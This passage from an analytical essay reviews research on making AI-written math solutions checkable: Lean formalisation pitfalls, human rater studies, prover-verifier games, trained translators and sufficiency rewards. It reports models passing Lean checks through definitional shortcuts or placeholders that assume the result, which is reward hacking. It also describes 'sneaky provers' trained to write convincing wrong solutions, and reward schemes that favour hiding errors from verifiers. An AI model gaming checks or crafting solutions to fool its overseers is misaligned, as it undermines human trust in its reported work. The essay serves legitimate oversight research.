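Even when a proof is checked in Lean, someone needs to check that the Lean code states the paper's main theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses OpenAI's release of 722 papers. The release included Lean code for 290 theorems, but in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, the Lean code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, proves one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these cases states the main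 theorem, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume it does.

The blog also gives an example of a small slip in a formal statement. A natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean is that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The slip would do little damage, since Lean would reject any proof of the statement. A mistranslation is dangerous when the resulting statement can be proved, as with the misread discount.

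*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) argues that checking a statement takes much less work than checking its proof, because statements and definitions are usually far shorter. That is true of the pens problem and of most school mathematics. At the research level, statements and definitions can still be long. In one AI-generated formalisation of the classification of finite simple groups, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena reports no one who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

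Some models also satisfy the checker without doing the mathematics. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes one project in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed by using a shortcut in a definition. In another, an audit rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they used a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. These tricks are easier to deal with than a misread question. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists routine tests for a claimed proof, such as checking that the whole project compiles and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms.

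A reader who can't follow the code still has to take all of this on trust. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a result because Lean verified it is basically an appeal to authority. Lean is a far better authority than a chatbot's confident tone, but its verification doesn't give the reader a reason they can examine.

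### Students with step-by-step formal checks

The closest study with human participants is *LeanSide* (2026), which gave Lean-backed checks to students who couldn't write Lean proofs. The students submitted 137 ordinary written proofs across 50 problems, and the system marked individual steps. Students mostly used their own judgement to decide whether an error message was right, and in 11 rounds of checking they concluded that it was wrong. One said that "it's much easier to decide if one step is correct" than to be confident in a whole proof.

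The system sometimes proved an unfaithful version of a step and turned its indicator green. This mistake is harder to notice than a false alarm, because an unexpected error message gives a student a reason to look again and a green mark does not. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, coloured highlights led students to accept more wrong answers even though the highlights did not certify that anything was correct. A green mark backed by a real proof of the wrong statement could mislead students even more.

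*LeanTutor* (2025) formally checks a student's proof by translating it into Lean one step at a time, using a staff solution as a guide, and then writes feedback. Human evaluators scored the feedback for accuracy, relevance, readability and how much of the answer it gave away. These scores don't measure how well readers of the feedback judge a proof.

No published study appears to have compared how accurately people judge mathematical solutions with and without formal step checks. A useful study would include some steps that were mistranslated into formal language but still received a green mark, and would show half of the participants the assumptions behind each mark in plain English. If those participants caught a wrong assumption, such as "the discount is 25% of the note", and the others accepted the green mark, the benefit would come more from the written assumption than from the proof.

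## Training models to write solutions that can be checked

Rewriters, reference solutions and formal checks all deal with a solution after a model has written it. Developers could instead train the model to write checkable solutions. Ordinary training doesn't aim for this, and some evidence suggests that it makes solutions harder to check.

### What ordinary training does to v_bal

Zhu and colleagues scored two small models at four points in their training. These were the base model, which has only learned to predict text, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after preference optimisation, and the released version. These are the scores for Tulu3.1-8B:

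| Stage | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K v_bal | GSM8K FP | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 v_bal | MATH500 FP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.4% | 0.737 | 0.703 | 15.7% | 0.691 | 0.724 |
| After fine-tuning | 65.9% | 0.854 | 0.717 | 30.6% | 0.755 | 0.626 |
| After preference optimisation | 82.2% | 0.823 | 0.602 | 45.1% | 0.779 | 0.602 |
| Released | 88.2% | 0.839 | 0.656 | 48.8% | 0.782 | 0.606 |

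On GSM8K, preference optimisation lowered the FP score from 0.717 to 0.602, so raters caught fewer of the wrong answers they had first accepted. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made all responses more fluent, which removed cues that would have helped raters spot the wrong ones.

The mistakes that remained may also have been harder to recognise. Suppose the training fixed half of the model's mistakes, which is roughly the net drop, and did not change how it wrote. If raters had been catching 84% of the mistakes that were fixed and 60% of those that remained, the FP score would have fallen by exactly this much, assuming the FP cell holds the same share of the wrong answers at both stages. Comparing only the questions the model got wrong at both stages would help separate the two explanations.

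Across two models and four benchmarks, v_bal fell after preference optimisation in both GSM8K comparisons and rose in the other six, by 0.010 to 0.054. Raters rejected fewer wrong answers in most comparisons, but in all eight they accepted more of the right answers they had first rejected, by up to 0.229. Outside GSM8K, this gain was larger than the loss on wrong answers. The results are consistent with the models' writing becoming more persuasive, but they don't support a general claim that preference optimisation makes answers harder to judge.

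### Are more accurate models harder to check?

Zhu and colleagues also compared seven finished models and concluded that the most accurate tend to have the lowest v_bal.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K v_bal | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 v_bal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 32.9% | 0.765 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 46.5% | 0.764 |
| Tulu3.1-8B | 88.2% | 0.788 | 48.8% | 0.782 |
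| Grok-4 | 92.7% | 0.627 | 78.7% | 0.765 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 98.5% | 0.567 |
| Llama4-Maverick | 97.2% | 0.640 | 90.3% | 0.833 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.8% | 0.653 | 98.0% | 0.516 |

On MATH500, the trend depends on two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. Among the other five, the most accurate has the highest v_bal. On GSM8K, a clear gap separates the first three models from the last four, but there is no decline within either group. Size doesn't explain the gap, because Qwen3-8B has about as many parameters as the small models, although Zhu and colleagues count it among the frontier models.

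The low scores are based on very few mistakes. A model that is right on 98% of 200 questions gets about four wrong, and those four determine half of its v_bal. The researchers may have scored several attempts at each question. DeepSeek-V3's FP score on MATH500 is 0.014, averaged over three raters, and a nonzero average that small is possible only if at least one rater had 23 or more wrong answers in that cell. But repeated attempts would mostly repeat the same few failures, so the score still reflects only a handful of questions.

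The errors on those questions are probably the hardest to see. Some of the answers marked wrong may also be correct. If the answer key or the automatic grader were wrong on 1% of questions, this would account for half of the apparent errors of a model that scores 98%, and a rater who rightly accepted those answers would be marked wrong.

Another kind of test avoids this problem by using only correct solutions. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) took the reasoning of 12 open models on problems that all of them had solved. They gave a much weaker model increasingly long portions of the reasoning, starting with the first few per cent, and recorded how often it could finish the problem. Their score, called transfer utility, is high when the reasoning helps the weak model early and often.

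More accurate models tended to score lower on transfer utility, with a rank correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh out of twelve. But the relationship is weak, since the overall rankings in the paper's main table give a correlation of only about −0.17, and Kimi-K2-Thinking came third for accuracy and first for transfer utility. The study also used the models' raw reasoning, which a justification leaves out.

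Transfer utility seems to matter for checking mathematics. Roytburg and colleagues had weak models judge whether solutions to MATH problems were correct. The solutions they flagged as wrong were much more likely to be wrong when the reasoning came from a model with high transfer utility (a rank correlation of 0.87 for natural errors and 0.90 for inserted ones). Among correct answers, the scores from three reward models were almost unrelated to transfer utility, so training against such reward models would do little to encourage it.

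### Rewarding only the final answer

The clearest case of training that makes solutions harder to check comes from *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems, rewarding only correct final answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it started to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although many still ended in the right answer.

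Before this training, contractors with 45 seconds per solution could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones. Afterwards, they were less accurate and slower. The loss was greatest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, whose solutions readers most need to check.

Rewarding only correct final answers gives a model no incentive to keep its text readable. Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that such training allows a model's language to drift arbitrarily far from human usage, whereas supervised fine-tuning limits the drift. In one of their examples, a small Llama model trained only on final answers to GSM8K problems confuses the price of grooming a dog with the price of the dog, which the problem never mentions.

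### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues wanted to keep the gain in accuracy without losing the readers. Their method adapts an earlier idea, the prover-verifier game, in which a prover writes solutions and a weaker verifier judges them. They call a prover checkable if two conditions hold:

- **Completeness:** The prover's solution to every problem is correct, and the verifier accepts it.
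- **Soundness:** The verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

The verifier must satisfy both completeness and soundness, because one that accepted everything would be complete but not sound, and one that rejected everything would be sound but not complete. No real model meets either condition perfectly, so the researchers look for provers and verifiers that come close to meeting both.

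To train for soundness, they need wrong solutions that are hard to catch. One model therefore plays two roles, depending on its prompt. As the helpful prover, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. As the sneaky prover, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier. Training then runs in rounds:

1. The verifier sees pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, and learns to give the right one a higher score.
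2. The prover practises both roles against this verifier, on a separate set of problems.
3. The round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones.
4. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data. Both models return to their starting state, and the next round begins.

The only labels are the correct final answers. No person marks any steps.

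The reward in the version that worked best depends on the verifier's score for a solution, measured from the average score of several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the prover writes four solutions to the pens problem:

| Answer | Score relative to average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14 | +1.2 | +1.2 | −1.2 |
| $17 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| $14 | −0.6 | −1 | −1 |
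| $17 | −1.1 | −1 | −1 |

Any solution with a below-average score gets −1, whatever its answer. The helpful prover therefore gets a lower reward for a correct but unconvincing solution (−1) than for a mildly convincing wrong one (−0.5). This reward nevertheless worked better than a stricter one that put correctness first. Under the stricter reward, the two roles soon developed different styles, and a very small model could identify which role had written a solution. A verifier trained on such solutions can learn to recognise the style and ignore the mathematics.

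The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds. An early solution to a problem about selling lemonade rambles about the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one concerns two flatmates who share the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet, where a gallon costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. Its only mistake is to calculate 1150/400 as 3.25, which leads to 4 gallons and a cost of $100 each. The correct quotient is 2.875, so they need 3 gallons and pay $75 each.

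### What the theory guarantees

Kirchner and colleagues analyse an idealised version of the game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the provers respond as well as they can. They prove that completeness and soundness hold exactly when the players are at equilibrium.

At equilibrium, the verifier is sound, meaning that it accepts no wrong solution. A verifier that judged every solution correctly would have no loss, so a verifier that moves first can always achieve zero loss, and at equilibrium it does. If it would still accept some wrong solution that it hasn't yet been shown, the sneaky prover could get a higher reward by switching to that solution. The prover's current strategy would then not be its best response, so the players would not be at equilibrium.

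The proof assumes that a prover can write any solution at all, which no real model can. It also counts a solution as correct whenever its final answer is correct. A verifier that calculated the $14 and ignored the steps would therefore satisfy both conditions, and the prover could write anything above the answer. The theorem doesn't require readable steps, so if the game produces them, it must be because the verifier is too weak to check answers without them.

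### How weak the verifier should be

Kirchner and colleagues tested verifiers of different sizes, measured by the computation used in pretraining. Training was stable and went similarly when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover filled its solutions with phrases about defining "useful concepts". When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high, but the solutions were hard to read and the verifier didn't become harder to fool.

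The researchers suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work at all, and that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They also acknowledge that better training settings might have made both cases work. Another possible reason is that a large verifier can solve the problems unaided, which would put little pressure on the prover to show its working.

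Within the workable range, verifiers became more robust over the rounds. New sneaky provers trained to attack them needed more and more training to succeed. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier that had a hundredth of the prover's computation.

### Contractors with 45 seconds

For their main human test, Kirchner and colleagues recruited 75 contractors, compared with the 19 students in Zhu and colleagues' study. They dropped four contractors who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements. Contractors had 45 seconds per solution, no calculator or scratch paper, and no feedback on whether their judgements were right. They saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the starting model, from the helpful prover after each round, and from two stages of the model trained only for correctness.

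Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds went on. By the end they did about as well as they had with the starting model, while the prover solved many more problems. The training reversed the losses from the early rounds and avoided the decline that came with training for correctness alone, but it did not make solutions easier to check than they were at the start.

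The paper shows the contractors' accuracy only in graphs. If the judgements covered ten versions of the model, each version would have had about 1,600, and an accuracy near 80% would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point. The true standard error is larger because the judgements came from only 71 people, but random noise is a much smaller concern here than in most studies of justifications.

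Two features of the design complicate the comparison with the correctness-only model:

- The researchers used only problems for which a model had produced both right and wrong solutions. A more accurate model produces this mixture on harder problems. The correctness-only model was the most accurate, so some of the contractors' difficulty may come from the problems. For the helpful prover the same effect works against the result, because contractors improved even as its problems presumably got harder.
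- The instructions told contractors to judge the whole solution, but the researchers seem to have scored them against the final answer. A contractor who rejected a page of nonsense that ended in the right number would have counted as mistaken.

The evidence about deliberately misleading solutions is much weaker. According to the abstract, people's accuracy on the sneaky prover's solutions fell during training, but that finding comes from an earlier pilot that the researchers call potentially flawed. Ten contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness could have caused the decline, or practice could have hidden a larger one.

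The same pilot produced the human results for the verifier as large as the prover and for a variant of the game without assigned roles. The variant made no significant difference to people. The main test therefore shows that people can judge the helpful prover's unintentional mistakes, but no sound test measures how well they resist solutions written to fool them.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. A later paper by Yegon Kim and Juho Lee gives accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model.

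A tax of 20 points could use up most of the benefit. Suppose a reader judges the less accurate model's clear solutions correctly 85% of the time and the more accurate model's obscure ones 65% of the time, whether the answers are right or wrong. These two reader accuracies are invented. For every 100 answers:

| | Obscure model, 80% right | Clear model, 60% right |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 52 | 51 |
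| Wrong answers accepted | 7 | 6 |
| Right answers rejected | 28 | 9 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 | 34 |

The reader accepts almost the same answers in both cases. The clear model would have an advantage if rejecting a right answer had serious consequences, or if the reader could send rejected problems elsewhere.

There are two views on whether the tax is avoidable. Sullivan and Koller prove that any limit on language drift also limits the reward a model can reach, and they suggest that this may explain findings such as DeepSeek-R1's, where a penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning more readable but reduced performance. Their measure of drift is the divergence between human text and the model's output:

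> LD(π) = average over questions *x* of KL( human(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) )

Here π is the model, and its output includes the final answer as well as the reasoning. The divergence grows without limit as the model gives less and less probability to something that people sometimes write. People sometimes get the pens problem wrong, so a model that became certain of $14 would drift without limit by this measure, even if its working stayed in plain English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers, and that they haven't shown how steep the trade-off is in practice. The theorem doesn't establish that readable reasoning has to reduce accuracy.

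Kirchner and colleagues think their figure may overstate how much accuracy is lost by training for legibility, because they trained the model to find the answer and explain it in the same text. A second model could instead rewrite the first model's rough working as a legible solution, so the first model's reasoning would not need to be legible.

### Translating a finished solution

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first train a solver for correctness alone and then freeze it. A translator receives the problem and the solver's solution, and rewrites the solution while keeping its answer. A sneaky translator receives the same inputs plus the true answer, and writes a convincing solution that ends in a different answer. They train the verifier on the output of both translators.

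This changes the meaning of completeness. Kirchner and colleagues require the prover to be correct on every problem, whereas Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept correct solutions, so their system can be checkable and still make mistakes. They also add a faithfulness condition, which requires the translation to end in the solver's answer, even if that answer is wrong.

They used Llama-2-7B for the solver and the translators, and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier. On 1,024 test problems in the style of GSM8K, the results were:

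| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, changing about two answers in the whole test. Translation therefore loses almost no accuracy, but the design nearly guarantees this. The translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, and a translation with any other answer gets a penalty.

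The 22.3% comes from Kim and Lee's own version of the ordinary game, which probably overstates the tax. Their prover is far weaker than a GPT-4 model. They used a different training algorithm and loss, gave the sneaky prover the true answer, and stopped after round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores. Their ordinary prover also had to write its proof without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee mention as another possible main cause of the tax. A fairer comparison would let it reason privately before writing the proof.

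Kim and Lee ran no human test, so it is unknown whether the translations are easier to check. They report that the translations became shorter and more structured, and give an example that asks for the total number of books a library lent over two days, if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. Before training, the translator wrote out every step, including 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, it stated that yesterday's figure was 42 and today's was 3 × 42 = 126, then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition.

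The sneaky translator's final version contains the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. To tell which solution is right, a reader has to remember that the question asks for a total, and then add the numbers. A verifier that can already do this gains nothing from seeing the addition written out, so training against it gives the translator little reason to keep that step. The verifier, Qwen2-1.5B, has about a fifth as many parameters as the translator but is a newer model, so it may be too strong for its role. One example can't show how often this happens, but these two solutions are not very legible.

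### The translator's reward when the solver is wrong

For each solution, the translator writes four versions. The verifier scores them, and the scores are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If *v*′ is the rescaled score, the faithful translator's reward is:

> answer differs from the solver's: −2
>
> same answer, v′ at or below 0: −2
>
> same answer, v′ above 0, solver right: +v′
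>
> same answer, v′ above 0, solver wrong: −v′

An above-average translation of a wrong solution always earns more than a below-average one. The above-average translation earns −*v*′, and *v*′ can't exceed about 1.73 among four scores, so its reward is always better than the −2 for a low score. This largely undoes the penalty that the last line seems to place on convincing translations of wrong answers.

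The training algorithm compares each version's reward with the average reward of the other three, and makes the version more likely if the difference is positive. Suppose all four versions keep the solver's answer and have the scores below:

| v′ | Reward, solver right ($14) | Difference from the others | Reward, solver wrong ($17) | Difference from the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 1.34 | +2.53 | −1.34 | +0.14 |
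| 0.45 | 0.45 | +1.33 | −0.45 | +1.33 |
| −0.45 | −2 | −1.93 | −2 | −0.74 |
| −1.34 | −2 | −1.93 | −2 | −0.74 |

Training strongly favours the most convincing version when the solver is right. When the solver is wrong, training favours the version just above average. The most convincing version of the $17 solution still becomes slightly more likely, while the two least convincing versions become less likely.

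In Kim and Lee's idealised game, the reward increases with the verifier's score, and they note that both translators are trying to trick the verifier when the answer is wrong. This does no harm at equilibrium, because the verifier can't be tricked, but it might do harm with a real verifier, and is more likely to with a person who has 45 seconds.

The translator also isn't told whether the solver's solution is right, so it can adjust its style to correctness only if it can judge the solution itself. The solver was trained on the same problems later used to train the translators, and is presumably right on them more often than on new problems, where it is right 57% of the time, so the translator gets less practice with wrong solutions during training than it will need.

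### A trained translator or a prompted rewriter

Reflect-and-rephrase also rewrites a finished solution while keeping its answer, but it uses prompts and alternative solutions instead of training.

| | Reflect-and-rephrase | Trained translator |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before use | Writing two prompts | Training a solver, then translators and a verifier over eight rounds |
| Cost per answer | Several alternative solutions and two calls to the rewriter | One call to the translator |
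| Labels needed | None | Correct answers to 16,000 problems |
| When the original answer is wrong | Marks the errors it suspects | Writes up the wrong answer clearly, with no warning |
| Judged by | Three LLM raters | The verifier it trained against |

With four alternatives, reflect-and-rephrase adds six model calls to each answer, while the translator adds one. However, Kim and Lee sampled 256,000 solver solutions to prepare their training data. If all calls use the same compute, the translator would need to handle about 50,000 answers to save as many calls as the sampling used, and more to make up for the training itself. A popular chatbot would reach that number quickly, but for a researcher with a few hundred solutions to check, reflect-and-rephrase is clearly the better choice.

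The need for labels matters more for new research problems, which don't come with answers as school problems do. A translator would therefore have to learn on school problems and carry the skill over to research problems. Kirchner and colleagues expect that training on varied problems would help with this, but they trained on only one dataset. A prompted rewriter doesn't need labels, but it fails when the alternatives share the original mistake.

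Reflect-and-rephrase and the translator differ most in how they treat a wrong answer. Suppose the solver takes off $5 for the discount because it calculated 25% of Maya's $20 note. Reflect-and-rephrase can point out that the 25% should come off the $8 price. The translator is told to keep the solver's reasoning and explain every step. A good translation would read "25% of Maya's $20 note is $5", which exposes the mistake to anyone who looks back at the question. A bad one would read "The 25% discount is $5", which hides it. The reward favours whichever version the verifier rates as slightly more convincing than average, which could easily be the bad one.

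A system could combine the two approaches by showing the translation with the trained verifier's score. This would warn the reader about some wrong answers, but a score alone rates only the answer and doesn't point to the discount.

### Rewarding sufficient reasoning

Later work has tried a simpler way to train for checkability, without a sneaky prover. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measure whether a model's reasoning is enough to determine an answer. They delete the final answer from the reasoning and ask a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to supply it, once with the question and once without. The reasoning scores 1 for sufficiency if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise.

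They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and algorithmic exercises. When they rewarded only correct answers, sufficiency fell on 17 of the tasks. On matrix manipulation, for example, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. When they added the sufficiency score to the reward, sufficiency rose and accuracy stayed about the same, so there was no visible legibility tax. The model could have raised its score by copying the question into its reasoning, but sufficiency also rose on a stricter measure that removes such copies.

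Fine-tuning on good examples before reinforcement learning did even more. Yu and colleagues had a stronger model, o3-mini, explain solutions to eight of the tasks as if to a student, then fine-tuned the small model on 512 of these explanations. After reinforcement learning, it reached a sufficiency of about 0.75, compared with less than 0.1 without the explanations, and its accuracy was also higher. This isn't a clean test of the tax, because the explanations taught the model how to do the tasks as well as how to write, but clarity and accuracy can evidently improve together.

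Sufficiency is a doubtful target for exposing errors, however, because the training adds it to the reward whether or not the answer is correct. Four solutions to the pens problem would earn:

| Solution | Reward for the answer | Reward for sufficiency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14, with clear steps | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $14, with vague steps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $17, and GPT-4o-mini replies $17 with or without the question | 0 | 1 | 1 |
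| $17, but GPT-4o-mini replies $14 once it sees the question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The solutions in the last two rows are both wrong, but the one whose error GPT-4o-mini misses gets a higher reward than the one whose error it catches. Giving the sufficiency reward only when the answer is correct would remove this incentive to hide errors.

Kirchner and colleagues' 2024 contractor tests appear to be the only ones in which people judged mathematical solutions from a model trained to write checkable ones. Yu and colleagues, Kim and Lee, and Roytburg and colleagues used no human raters, and Roytburg and colleagues only propose training for transfer utility.
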